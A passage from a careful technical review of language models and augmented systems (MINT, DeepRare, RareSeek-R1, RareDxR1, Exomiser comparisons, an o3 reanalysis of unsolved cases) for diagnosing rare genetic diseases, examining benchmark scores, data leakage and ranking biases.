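Extra training can make a model much better at particular diseases. In *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a method called MINT to train a small general model, Llama-3.2-3B, on data from 6,522 patients with about 528 genetic diseases, an average of 12 patients per disease.

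A separate model analysed the patients' findings and facial photographs and produced ten likely and ten unlikely diagnoses for each patient. The language model, which never received the photographs, was then trained to write the likely diagnoses more often and the unlikely ones less often.

The researchers tested the result on 5,980 clinic notes that a program had written from phenopackets:

| | Top-1, 72 diseases in training | Top-10 | Top-1, 396 diseases not in training | Top-10 |
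|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.4% | 5.1% | 11.3% | 20.0% |
| After MINT | 47.6% | 66.9% | 7.0% | 10.5% |

Before this training, the model was more accurate on the diseases left out of the training than on those included. MINT then lowered its accuracy on the left-out diseases, roughly halving its top-10 accuracy. The model must have already learned some of those diseases, since it could name them before training and often could not afterwards.

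Wang and colleagues found that 377 of the 396 diseases never appeared in the training lists, as either likely or unlikely answers. This is a likely reason the model missed them, since training had taught it to answer from a limited set of names that did not include theirs.

Training on only a fifth of the training patients, or two to three per disease, raised top-10 accuracy on new patients from the same database from 5.2% to 19.3%. Training on all of them raised it to 53.0%. These examples go from findings to diagnosis, and ordinary medical text may offer little practice in that direction. It is unclear how much of the gain came from new knowledge and how much from practice at recalling diseases that were already in the model's earlier training data.

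Training on examples can also make a model rely too much on a single word. When the researchers trained the same base model only on correct answers, it ranked hypertrichosis (excessive hair growth) above Cornelia de Lange syndrome for patients with that syndrome. The patients' records mentioned hirsutism, another word for excess hair, but also joined eyebrows and other facial features much more typical of the syndrome. MINT, whose training had included hypertrichosis as a wrong answer for patients with such features, ranked the syndrome first.

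### Diseases newer than the model

The only diseases a standalone model certainly never learned are those first described after its training data ends. The data may cover the gene or similar patients, but the model cannot name the disease.

By an often-quoted estimate, researchers describe 260 to 280 new genetic diseases a year. A model whose training data is two years old would therefore lack 520 to 560 of them, about 6% to 7% of the 8,333 diseases in the HPO annotations. That is far too few to explain why GPT-4o missed the diagnosis for about four in five patients in Phenopacket Store, unless the collection contains an unusually large share of very recently described diseases.

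Groza and colleagues expect models to do worse on recently described diseases, but did not test this. Comparing new diseases with old ones would not isolate the effect of recency, because new diseases also tend to be very rare and to have few papers about them. A better test would compare an older and a newer version of one model on diseases first described between their training cutoffs, and on equally rare diseases described earlier. The newer version's extra improvement on the first group would show the effect of having those diseases in its training data.

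Phenotype-based software has the same gap, but a curator can close it by adding an entry, without retraining anything.

### Well-studied genes and the order of the list

Researchers can test ranking separately from recall by putting the correct answer in the prompt. *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models* did this with genes in 1,353 solved cases from three American and British sources. The models received each patient's findings and a shuffled list of 5, 25 or 50 candidate genes that always included the correct one. GPT-4, the best of the five models, ranked the correct gene first only about 30% of the time.

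The models tended to rank a gene higher if it had more entries in ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants. Genes with many entries are usually well studied, so they appear more often in training text. Favouring them is partly reasonable, because they often cause the more common genetic diseases. But in Kim and colleagues' test, six of the ten genes that GPT-4 named most often did not cause any patient's disease.

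A gene's position in the prompt also affected its rank, although the position carried no information. In the plotted results, genes near the end of the list received worse ranks on average. One sentence in the article states the opposite, but it conflicts with the plot and the rest of its paragraph.

To reduce these effects, the researchers randomly divided the candidate genes into groups of five. GPT-3.5 estimated how likely each gene in a group was to be the cause, and the researchers averaged its estimates over repeated rounds with different groups. This method helped GPT-3.5 find more of the right genes in all three sets of patients, especially when the list of candidates was long. The method added nothing to GPT-3.5's knowledge, so at least some of its original errors came from ranking.

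All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to order. Shuffling the list and asking again is an easy way to check.

### The pull of common diagnoses

Sometimes a model's first answer is wrong on a rare disease test but would have been the best answer in a general practice. Suppose a man has burning pain in his hands and feet and protein in his urine. Diabetes can cause both. So can Fabry disease, an inherited disorder in which a fatty substance builds up in cells, and hereditary transthyretin amyloidosis, in which a faulty protein forms deposits in nerves and organs. With invented numbers for a population of one million:

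| Disease | People who have it | Share with both findings | People with both findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Fabry disease | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Hereditary transthyretin amyloidosis | 10 | 20% | 2 |

The two findings are 25 times as common in people with Fabry disease as in people with diabetes, but diabetes is 2,500 times as common as Fabry disease. Of the 1,012 people with both findings, about 99% have diabetes and 1% have Fabry disease, so a doctor with no other information should rank diabetes first.

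On a test that includes only rare diseases, diabetes is never the correct answer. The mix of patients on the test also sets the starting odds, so the same findings can give different chances of Fabry disease. The chance is 10/12, or 83%, if each disease appears in proportion to how common it is in the population, and 50/(50 + 20), or 71%, if each disease has the same number of patients.

LIRICAL gives every rare disease the same starting odds, which suits such a test well. A language model has no explicit starting odds and is more likely to write disease names that often follow similar words in its training text. This favours common diseases and rare ones that doctors write about a lot.

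The prompt can correct part of this problem. In the ten-language study, it specified a genetic disease, which should exclude ordinary diabetes. GPT-4o still missed the diagnosis in about four in five patients, so common non-genetic diseases probably explain few of those misses. The model could still be biased towards the best-known genetic diseases, because the prompt doesn't exclude them.

Training a model to favour rare diseases would raise its test score but could make it worse for ordinary patients. If the model ranked Fabry disease first for everyone in the example, it would be wrong for 1,002 of the 1,012 people.

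## Language models combined with search, case libraries and phenotype software

Another program can suggest the right disease when a language model misses it. Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025), in *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, built a simple system of this kind, RareScale, for conversations between a patient and a family doctor. They used a language model and an expert system (a program that applies stored medical rules) to simulate conversations about more than 575 rare diseases, then trained a small model on them to propose candidate diseases. A general model uses these candidates and the patient's conversation to make the final list, which can also include common diseases.

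The candidates raised the general models' top-5 accuracy by more than 17%, but had a smaller effect on the first answer. Nguyen and colleagues report that GPT-4o's top-1 accuracy on 3,403 simulated conversations rose from 28.6% without the candidates to 33.1% with them. Schumacher and colleagues report a score of 88.8% for the small model's candidates on conversations written by GPT-4o. If that is the share of lists containing the correct disease, most of the remaining errors came from ranking. The test conversations were simulated in the same way as the training ones, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method works for real patients.

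Phenotype-based software solves some cases that language models miss, so it can also supply candidate diagnoses. More elaborate systems give the model evidence for choosing between them.

### Search on its own

Looking things up does not automatically help. Zhao and colleagues compared their system, DeepRare, with several simpler additions to a language model. The table gives top-1 accuracy averaged over seven public test sets, with HPO terms as input and GPT-4o as the judge:

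| System | Average top-1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o in MDAgents | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with retrieval | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek with web search | 27.5% |
| DeepRare, using DeepSeek-V3 | 57.2% |

MDAgents, in which several copies of a model take on different roles and discuss the case, made GPT-4o less accurate. The effect of web search is unclear because Zhao and colleagues name the underlying model as DeepSeek-V3 in one place and DeepSeek-R1 in another. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 33.0% without search, so search either made almost no difference or lowered the score.

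With retrieval, a program finds text related to the patient and adds it to the prompt. The 4-point gain in the table depends on one test set of 40 patients from the Matchmaker Exchange (MME), on which accuracy rose from 5.0% to 42.5%. Excluding that set, DeepSeek-V3 averages 30.8% without retrieval and 29.5% with it. One likely reason retrieval doesn't help on the other sets is that a search for common findings such as seizures and short stature returns pages about many diseases, most of them irrelevant.

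### How DeepRare works

DeepRare gives a central language model access to more than 40 tools and sources. It accepts free text, HPO terms, genetic variants or any combination, and works through these steps:

1. **Extract the findings.** A language model summarises the clinic note, and a second program matches each finding to the closest HPO term.
2. **Search.** The system looks for relevant pages in sources such as PubMed, Orphanet, OMIM and Wikipedia. It also searches a library of 67,795 earlier cases for similar patients.
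3. **Run phenotype-based software.** PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder each rank diseases from the HPO terms.
4. **Form first hypotheses.** The central model reads all of these results and proposes five rare diseases, with reasons and references.
5. **Add genetic data, if there are any.** Exomiser ranks the patient's genes and variants, and the central model revises its list.
6. **Check each hypothesis.** The system looks up the proposed diseases and asks the central model whether each one is correct for this patient.
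7. **Repeat or finish.** If the model rejects every disease, the system searches more widely and starts again. Otherwise it writes a final list of five, and a program tests whether the links in the references work.

For the boy with the displaced lens, the first list might include Marfan syndrome and Weill-Marchesani syndrome. Looking up Weill-Marchesani syndrome in step 6 would show that people with it are short, which the boy is not. The check could still miss errors, because the same model produces the list and evaluates it.

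Errors in the first step, extracting HPO terms, affect every later step. Five physicians compared three ways of extracting these terms from 366 clinical records, without knowing which method produced which result. They marked DeepRare's terms as incorrect for 13.1% of records, compared with 58.4% when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the terms directly. DeepRare's mistakes included reducing "recurrent hypoglycemia" to "hypoglycemia" and inferring sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from a mention of an autoinflammatory syndrome.

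### DeepRare's scores

DeepRare's average top-1 accuracy over the seven public sets was 57.18%, and the next best method reached 33.39%. The table compares DeepRare with its central model alone on these sets and on records from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai:

| Test set | Cases | DeepSeek-V3 alone | DeepRare | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME (RareBench) | 40 | 5.0% | 70.0% | 65 |
| MyGene2, shared by families | 146 | 20.8% | 72.6% | 52 |
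| RAMEDIS (RareBench) | 624 | 40.1% | 72.6% | 33 |
| LIRICAL cases (RareBench) | 370 | 33.2% | 56.0% | 23 |
| Xinhua Hospital | 975 | 42.4% | 58.3% | 16 |
| HMS, a German clinic (RareBench) | 88 | 42.1% | 57.0% | 15 |
| MIMIC-IV-Rare, American hospital notes | 1,875 | 14.6% | 29.2% | 15 |
| DDD, developmental disorders | 2,283 | 34.0% | 43.0% | 9 |

The 57.18% average weights each set equally, so the 40 MME patients count as much as the 2,283 DDD cases. If the seven public sets are weighted by number of cases, DeepRare's accuracy is 43.7% and DeepSeek-V3's is 27.5%. DeepRare's lead over DeepSeek-V3 is then 16 points instead of 30, because DeepRare had its lowest scores on the two largest sets. The lead was also about 15 points on each of the three sets from hospitals and clinics.

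The DDD cases may be summaries of diseases, closer to textbook descriptions than to the records of individual patients. They cover 2,150 diseases, almost one per case, and come from a database that links genes to diseases and their typical features.

The choice of central model had a limited effect on DeepRare's performance. DeepRare averaged between 50.4% and 57.2% with five different central models, whereas the same models averaged between 26.1% and 33.0% on their own. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first of the five on its own but fourth inside DeepRare.

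Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with physicians who had more than ten years' experience with rare diseases and could use a search engine. Given the unedited notes of 163 outpatients, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first for 64.4% and the physicians for 54.6%, a difference of about 16 patients. In a paired test, this difference would not be statistically significant if only DeepRare or only the physicians were right for more than about 66 patients in total.

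With exome data (the sequence of the protein-coding parts of a patient's genes), DeepRare ranked the correct disease first for 69.1% of 168 patients, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser. DeepRare runs Exomiser and instructs its central model to prioritize Exomiser's results, so the 13-point difference measures what the rest of the system adds. Nguyen and colleagues compare the 69.1% with the 57.2% average for HPO terms alone, but those scores come from different patients, so the comparison does not measure how much the genetic data helped.

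### How much comes from similar cases

To find out which parts of DeepRare matter, Zhao and colleagues tested its central model with either the case library alone or the tools (including web search and phenotype-based software) and self-check alone. They used GPT-4o for the four RareBench sets and DeepSeek-V3 for 153 Xinhua patients whose diseases were not in the library.

| Top-1 accuracy | RAMEDIS | MME | LIRICAL cases | HMS | Xinhua, diseases not in library |
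|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 35.5% | 2.5% | 31.1% | 47.7% | 26.1% |
| With case library | 70.0% | 62.5% | 41.4% | 47.7% | 30.7% |
| With tools and self-check | 36.9% | 42.5% | 39.5% | 50.0% | 30.7% |
| Full system | 73.2% | 72.5% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 37.3% |

On RAMEDIS, the case library alone produced more than 90% of the full system's gain. RAMEDIS averages about eight patients per disease, and the library includes patients from the same collection. The system could therefore often find another RAMEDIS patient with the same disease, whose findings had been recorded in the same way. A program that returned the diagnosis of the most similar patient might also do well, and testing one would show how much the language model adds.

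The library may also contain the test patient under another description. Zhao and colleagues removed identical matches, but this could miss a patient who appears once as a list of HPO terms and once as a published case report. Nearly 50,000 of the library's cases come from the medical literature, as do the MME and LIRICAL patients. Web search could also find the original report.

The American hospital notes raise a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues put older records in the library and tested on newer ones. They merged repeat visits by the same patient in the Xinhua data but do not report doing so for the American notes, so the library may contain a test patient's earlier admission and diagnosis. A hospital could legitimately use its own old records this way, but for those patients the system would be finding an existing diagnosis rather than making a new one.

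Retrieving the source report cannot explain all of the improvement, because DeepRare still gained 16 points on the Xinhua patients, who came from the hospital's own records. For the 153 whose diseases were missing from the library, it gained 11 points, or 17 patients. Similar cases still helped somewhat, possibly by pointing the model towards related diseases. The results for these 153 patients are probably the best indication of what DeepRare can do for a disease that a hospital has never seen.

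### How much comes from the phenotype software

The tests above don't separate the effects of PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder from those of web search and the self-check, so the software's exact contribution is unknown. On its own, PhenoBrain ranked the correct disease first in 26.8% of cases on average, about as often as DeepSeek-V3. But it had the correct disease in its top five in 53.1% of cases, slightly more than any standalone language model in the study. A model that receives this list therefore has a good chance of finding the answer in it.

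On the MME patients, the phenotype software may account for most of the improvement credited to the tools. GPT-4o was right for 1 of the 40 patients on its own and for 17 with the tools and self-check, while PubCaseFinder alone was right for 16. PubCaseFinder draws partly on published case reports, which are also the source of the MME patients.

On the American hospital notes, PhenoBrain ranked the correct disease first in 8.1% of cases and PubCaseFinder in 1.1%, while DeepRare reached 29.2%. The phenotype software cannot have contributed much to DeepRare's result, and most of the gain over DeepSeek-V3 probably came from the case library, web search or the self-check.

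### Good references and wrong diagnoses

DeepRare gives references for each diagnosis that a doctor can open, which makes its answers easier to check than those of a standalone model. Specialists who reviewed a sample of its explanations agreed with 95.4% of the references on average, but a genuine, relevant reference can still support the wrong disease.

A review of 200 cases that DeepRare got wrong suggests that false facts were seldom the cause:

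| Type of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Gave the wrong weight to the evidence | 82 |
| Chose a disease with similar findings | 77 |
| Chose a disease with a related cause | 31 |
| Stated a false fact | 5 |
| Linked evidence to the wrong claim | 5 |

In 159 of the 200 cases, the system either misjudged which findings mattered or chose a disease that resembled the correct one. More searching may not fix these errors, because the descriptions of two similar diseases may both seem to fit the patient.

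### Patients who do not have a rare disease

DeepRare's instructions require every diagnosis to be a rare disease, so all its answers would be wrong for someone with ordinary diabetes. *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization* (2026) argues that even advanced models used for rare disease diagnosis cannot tell rare diseases from common ones. It introduces Hygieia, an agent that searches the web and retrieves similar patients, as DeepRare does, and adds a component that routes each case.

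Zhao and colleagues built an optional filter for the same purpose. They trained a small text classifier on 114,934 descriptions and tested it on 1,227 patients with rare diseases and 4,825 people who were healthy or had common diseases. DeepSeek-V3, asked directly whether each case was rare or common, served as the comparison. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| | Rare diseases recognised | Others wrongly labelled rare |
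|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,120 of 1,227 | about 3,030 of 4,825 |
| DeepRare's filter | 1,061 of 1,227 | about 200 of 4,825 |

DeepSeek-V3 labelled most of the people without a rare disease as having one. Its prompt described it as a rare disease specialist, which may have encouraged this. The filter made far fewer of these mistakes and missed only slightly more rare diseases.

Even the filter would produce many false alarms in general practice, where rare diseases are much less common than in this test. If 100 of 10,000 patients had a rare disease and the error rates stayed the same, the filter would correctly flag about 86 of them and wrongly flag about 410 other patients. Only about one in six flagged patients would have a rare disease.

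### RareSeek-R1 and its knowledge graph

Instead of looking everything up, a system can use a language model with extra training on rare diseases. Yang and colleagues built RareSeek-R1 from a 70-billion-parameter general model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. They first trained it on 149,341 texts:

| Training text | Number |
|---|---|
| Chinese hospital records, covering 263 rare diseases | 48,852 |
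| Textbooks, guidelines and encyclopedia entries | 35,722 |
| Artificial patients made from HPO and Orphanet annotations | 34,666 |
| Case reports from PubMed Central | 30,101 |

They then trained it on 17,477 worked examples of diagnostic reasoning. Physicians wrote 500 of these, and DeepSeek-R1 generated the rest. GPT-4o screened the generated examples, and physicians checked the doubtful ones.

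RareSeek-R1 can also consult a knowledge graph, a database that links diseases, findings, genes and variants. A program turns the patient's details into a database query, such as which diseases are linked to a given HPO term. If many diseases match, it ranks them by information content and passes the results to the language model. Phenotype-based software ranks diseases in a similar way, and much of the graph comes from the same HPO annotations that such software uses.

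The table shows how RareSeek-R1 did without the graph:

| Test cases | Diseases | Input | Top-1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,306 from its own hospital | 75 | Full record | 68.4% | OpenAI o1: 48.7% |
| 283 from other hospitals | 21 | Full record | 71.9% | GPT-5: 57.8% |
| 1,197 from RareBench | – | HPO terms | 39.2% | GPT-5: 35.3% |
| 5,213 from Phenopacket Store | 378 | HPO terms | 21.0% | Exomiser: 27.0% |

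The 71.9% shows that the model's ability carried over to hospitals that supplied no training records, at least for 21 diseases. These hospitals belong to the same regional data network as some of the training hospitals, so their records may look similar. RareSeek-R1 did much worse on RareBench, but the change of input explains a lot of the drop. When Yang and colleagues gave it only extracted HPO terms for its own hospital's patients, its accuracy fell from 68.4% to 19.2%.

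Familiarity with particular diseases probably affects accuracy too. In another test, RareSeek-R1 was given full records from 147 patients at the same Guangzhou hospital, who had 109 diseases. Without genetic data or the graph, it ranked the correct disease first for 31.2% of patients, less than half its accuracy on the main hospital set. This set averages fewer than two patients per disease, compared with 57 in the main set. The two sets may also differ in other ways, such as how many records already mention a genetic test result.

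Adding the graph raised accuracy on Phenopacket Store from 21.0% to 41.4%, compared with 27.0% for Exomiser under the same scoring rule. But for the 147 patients with full hospital records, accuracy rose only from 31.2% to 33.2%. In a third test, with 110 records of neurological and metabolic diseases, it rose from 47.3% to 58.2%.

The graph probably helps more when the patient's findings are already HPO terms, which match its entries exactly. Data leakage could also explain part of the large gain on Phenopacket Store, because some HPO annotations come from the papers that describe the test patients. In the 2026 fusion study, removing such annotations reduced the accuracy of a plain similarity score from 64.8% to 25.9%. Yang and colleagues report no similar check for their graph, so the 41.4% may be considerably too high.

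Even so, the comparison suggests that looking up annotations works better than training on them. RareSeek-R1 was trained partly on thousands of artificial patients made from HPO annotations, but it scored only 21.0% until it could query those annotations directly.

### RareDxR1's training on case reports

In *RareDxR1*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and tried to put the necessary knowledge into the model itself. They trained two versions from the general models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-Distill, each with 14 billion parameters, a fifth as many as RareSeek-R1.

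The training had three main parts. First, the researchers turned facts from HPO, Orphanet, OMIM and medical papers into questions and answers. Second, they had a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, work through 20,901 case notes from RareArena, the collection of published case reports. When DeepSeek-R1 missed the diagnosis, it tried again with its failed reasoning, reference material and other models' assessments. This produced 138,091 examples of reasoning for training the smaller models. Finally, the researchers trained the smaller models on the cases by rewarding correct answers, and made both the cases and the tasks harder over time.

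| Test cases | Version of RareDxR1 | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,025 from RareArena | Qwen | 32.7% | 55.5% | 44.9% |
| 590 American hospital notes | Qwen | 40.3% | 49.0% | 45.4% |
| RareBench, HPO terms | DeepSeek | 30.9% | 37.0% | 37.9% |

Training added 23 points on cases from the same source as the training data but 9 on the hospital notes, which were not used in training. On RareBench, the model gained 6 points and came within a point of DeepSeek-R1, which has nearly 50 times as many parameters. The model is useful because it is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, even if its lead shrinks on outside data.

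RareDxR1 and DeepRare both use test sets called MIMIC-IV-Rare, drawn from the same American database of hospital notes. The sets differ, so RareDxR1's 49.0% should not be compared with DeepRare's 29.2%. GPT-4o scored 29.2% on the RareDxR1 version, which has full notes, and 13.8% on the DeepRare version, which has extracted HPO terms and a different selection of patients.

The results also depend on how often each disease appeared in the training cases:

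| Training cases with the disease | Test cases | DeepSeek-R1 | RareDxR1, Qwen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 19.2% | 28.9% |
| 1 to 18 | 544 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| 19 or more | 429 | 51.3% | 69.2% |

About four-fifths of RareDxR1's lead over DeepSeek-R1 came from diseases with at least 19 training cases. For diseases with no training cases, RareDxR1 was right for 15 patients and DeepSeek-R1 for 10, too few to support a firm conclusion. In addition to learning from the case notes, RareDxR1 learned facts about diseases from the databases. One of the published figures must be wrong, because the results for the three groups give an overall accuracy of 53.5%, not the reported 55.5%.

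The Qwen version of RareDxR1 rose in accuracy to 60.3% on RareArena and 53.1% on the hospital notes when it could read retrieved reference material and other models' diagnoses before giving its final answer.

Retrieval has an advantage for diseases missing from a model's training. Nguyen and colleagues note that on diseases left out of MINT's training, a model with retrieval reached a top-1 accuracy of 13.8%, about twice MINT's.

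### The average benefit

In the meta-analysis by Nguyen and colleagues, augmented systems had a pooled top-1 accuracy of 52.5% (eight results), compared with 35.4% for standalone models (eleven results). The augmented group includes systems that use agents, retrieval or training on rare diseases.

The two groups faced different tests, so the 17-point difference does not cleanly measure what augmentation adds. Both Phenopacket Store results, which are among the lowest, belong to standalone models, while the augmented group includes RareSeek-R1's 68.4% from its own hospital. A simple average of the listed results is 52.5% for the augmented group and 37.5% for the standalone group. Leaving out the Phenopacket Store results and replacing RareSeek-R1's hospital score with its RareBench score changes these averages to 48.8% and 41.0%, which roughly halves the gap between them.

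Four studies avoid this problem by testing a model with and without augmentation on the same cases:

| System | Language model | Alone | Augmented | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RareScale | GPT-4o | 28.6% | 33.1% | 4.5 |
| RareAgents | Llama-3.1-70B | 41.7% | 55.9% | 14.2 |
| DeepRare | DeepSeek-V3 | 25.6% | 57.2% | 31.6 |
| MEDDxAgent | GPT-4o | 46.0% | 82.0% | 36.0 |

Augmentation helped in all four, but by very different amounts. The 25.6% for DeepSeek-V3 is approximate, and DeepRare's published results give 27.1%. MEDDxAgent's test had only 100 patients. Nguyen and colleagues warn that some studies in their review let the model choose from a fixed list of diseases, which is easier than naming one freely. No outside group had repeated any of the results.

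Data leakage is a concern for all four comparisons, but less so for the recent case reports in MAC Medline. This test set was used for MAC, a system in which several copies of GPT-4 discuss a case. MAC ranked the correct disease first for 34.1% of the patients in these reports, 14 to 18 percentage points more than the best standalone models. DeepRare had a similar gain on hospital and clinic records. However, MDAgents, which also relies on discussion between copies of a model, made GPT-4o less accurate in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

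## Diagnosis with genetic data and use by doctors

Laboratories that sequence patients normally use Exomiser with HPO terms to choose among the variants they have found, whereas most comparisons of Exomiser with language models use its phenotype-only mode. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier study in which several of Exomiser's developers tested the laboratories' approach on 4,877 solved cases from the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British programme that sequenced people with rare diseases and cancer. Exomiser ranked the correct gene first in 82.6% of these cases, in the top three in 91.3% and in the top ten in 93.6%. In Reese and colleagues' own benchmark, Exomiser in phenotype-only mode ranked the correct disease first in 35.5% of cases.

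### How a list of variants changes the task

Exomiser needs both genetic and phenotype data to rank causal variants well. *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* reports a test on exomes from 134 patients with rare retinal diseases. Exomiser ranked the causal variant first for 74% of patients and in the top five for 94% when it had their HPO terms, compared with 3% and 27% without them. Other programs also benefit from combining the two kinds of data. Kelly, Szabo and colleagues (2022), in *Phenotype-aware prioritisation of rare Mendelian disease variants*, compared the freely available tools on 134 retinal exomes, probably the same ones. Every tool ranked the right diagnosis first for about two-thirds of the patients, and LIRICAL did best overall.

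A hypothetical six-year-old girl has seizures, delayed speech and low muscle tone. Many genetic diseases cause this combination, so a ranking of about 20,000 genes based on these findings alone places the gene responsible for her disease 150th, too low for a doctor to find it.

Her genome helps only after a lot of filtering, since the average person has 4 to 5 million variants, according to *Towards a standard benchmark for phenotype-driven variant and gene prioritisation algorithms*. Suppose 40 genes remain after the laboratory applies the usual filters. That number is plausible because *Phenotype-first patient matching with SimPheny identifies diagnostic candidates beyond curated gene associations* reports that undiagnosed patients often have dozens to hundreds of rare variants that look harmful, of which typically only one or two cause the disease.

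| Gene | Rank by findings alone | Suspicious variant? | Rank among the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 genes that fit the findings better | 1–149 | No | – |
| The causal gene | 150 | Yes | 1 |
| Next-best candidate | 610 | Yes | 2 |
| 38 other genes | Below 610 | Yes | 3–40 |

The causal gene moves from 150th place to first because the girl has no suspicious variant in any of the 149 genes above it. This does not take much luck. If the other 39 genes on the list are a random sample of all 20,000, the chance that none of them is among the 149 is:

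(1 − 149/20,000)³⁹ ≈ 75%

Without the patient's findings, a random pick from the 40 genes would be right 2.5% of the time, close to the 3% Exomiser achieved on the retinal patients when it ran without HPO terms.

The 82.6% still can't be compared directly with the 35.5%, or with o1-preview's 23.6% on the same benchmark, because the patients were different and the 82.6% is for ranking genes rather than diseases. Exomiser gets credit for ranking *FBN1* first whether the patient has Marfan syndrome or geleophysic dysplasia 2, because both involve that gene, while a list of diseases has to distinguish the two. But a disease list gets credit for "Bardet-Biedl syndrome" without identifying which of at least 22 genes is at fault, whereas a gene list has to include the right one.

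All 4,877 cases also had a known genetic cause, which leaves out the patients whom sequencing did not help. Genomics England uses Exomiser, so the program may have helped solve some of the cases on which its developers later tested it.

### Language models and lists of candidate genes

A list of candidates should help a language model even more than it helps Exomiser, because the model no longer has to produce the right gene itself. In the test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4 had only the patients' findings and seldom named the right gene. Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues (2023), in *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization*, also gave GPT-4 a list that mixed the causal gene with 4 to 99 randomly chosen genes, and asked it to rank them. They concluded that language models can do this as well as dedicated software, or better.

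The table shows how often each tool ranked the causal gene first. The Saudi cases came from a database of findings that doctors had recorded in patients. The ClinVar cases paired recently added variants with findings copied from the HPO annotations for the disease.

| Genes on the list | 500 Saudi cases: GPT-4 | Exomiser | 100 ClinVar cases: GPT-4 | Exomiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.8% | 79.6% | 97% | 89% |
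| 25 | 77.8% | 65.6% | 85% | 84% |
| 50 | 68.4% | 57.2% | 78% | 84% |
| 75 | 61.8% | 51.6% | 74% | 82% |
| 100 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 70% | 82% |

Two of these figures differ in the journal version, Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues (2025), *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization*. It gives Exomiser 97.6% instead of 79.6% on the shortest Saudi lists, and GPT-4 87% instead of 78% on the ClinVar lists of 50. The new figures are probably misprints, because a second accuracy measure for these results is the same in both versions. Exomiser's 58.6% on the longest Saudi lists also looks wrong, because it is 7 points higher than on lists of 75, while the second measure is lower.

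The ClinVar test favours Exomiser because Exomiser looks up the same annotations that supplied the findings. The Saudi cases are closer to real use, and GPT-4 was clearly ahead on all but the longest lists. But neither test used Exomiser's ability to judge variants, because Kafkas and colleagues gave every gene a randomly generated variant and ignored the variant scores. GPT-4 left at least one gene out of its ranking for about a quarter of the lists in the table.

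Kafkas and colleagues then tried GPT-4 and Exomiser on the genomes of 32 families at a hospital in Riyadh. Filtering had left an average of 38 candidate genes per family. Two experts judged whether any of each tool's top five genes could plausibly explain the patient's condition. GPT-4 listed at least one plausible gene for 16 families and Exomiser for 11, and both tools did so for 10 of the same families. Five families had a known causal gene, which GPT-4 listed for all five and Exomiser for two. The sample is small, and a plausible gene is not a diagnosis, but the families' data had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have memorised the cases.

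Later results are more mixed. In *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models*, GPT-4 ranked the causal gene first only about 30% of the time. The best results with genetic data come from systems that combine language models with phenotype-based software. One such system, DeepRare, runs Exomiser as one of its steps and was more accurate than Exomiser alone.

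Some tests of language models with genetic data are much easier than the work of a laboratory. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the files in Phenopacket Store list only variants already identified as the cause, an average of 1.1 per patient, so the model has nothing to filter. Even so, RareSeek-R1 named the right disease first in only 47.9% of cases when given these variants alone.

### Reanalysing 376 unsolved cases

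Nguyen and colleagues searched for studies up to February 2026 and found none with prospective clinical validation, in which researchers follow new patients while doctors use the tool. Two studies released in June 2026 come closer to clinical use, but neither includes this kind of validation.

In a study published in *NEJM AI*, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI used a language model to re-examine the cases of 376 patients whose earlier genetic analysis had found no answer. Old cases are worth revisiting because knowledge about genes grows while the patient's genome stays the same. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes the method and results.

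The model was o3 Deep Research, which searches for sources before it answers. For each patient, it received HPO terms, age and sex, a table of variants that other software had filtered, and sometimes a clinician's notes or a descriptive diagnosis. The table listed each variant's rarity, its predicted effect on the protein, its ClinVar classification and the quality of the sequencing signal in each available family member. Most patients had data from both parents. The researchers asked the model for the most plausible genetic explanation and the evidence for it.

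At least two team members reviewed each candidate using the standard American criteria for classifying variants. They counted a diagnosis only if the variant met the criteria for pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified laboratory confirmed it, and the clinical team returned the result to the family.

The team had first developed the workflow on patients with known diagnoses. The model found the right gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 patients with various rare conditions. It found the right diagnosis in both runs for 45 of 57 patients with neuromuscular disease. In another 15 patients, it always named the right gene but found both disease-causing variants in only 12. The researchers used these cases to improve the prompt, so the scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new patients.

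Among the 376 unsolved cases, the work led to 18 diagnoses:

| Group | Patients diagnosed | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10 of 100 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 4 of 61 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 2 of 200 | 1.0% |
| All groups | 18 of 376 | 4.8% |

The overall yield depends heavily on the mix of patients. More than half of the cases were sudden deaths, many of which may have no single genetic cause. Without them, the yield is 16 of 176, or 9.1%. The early psychosis group is too small to give a precise estimate, since 2 of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 40%.

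Seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries, already made elsewhere but missing from the records the team had. The other 11 were new, or 2.9% of the cases. The rediscoveries are good evidence that the model can find correct diagnoses, and they also show how poorly institutions share information. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

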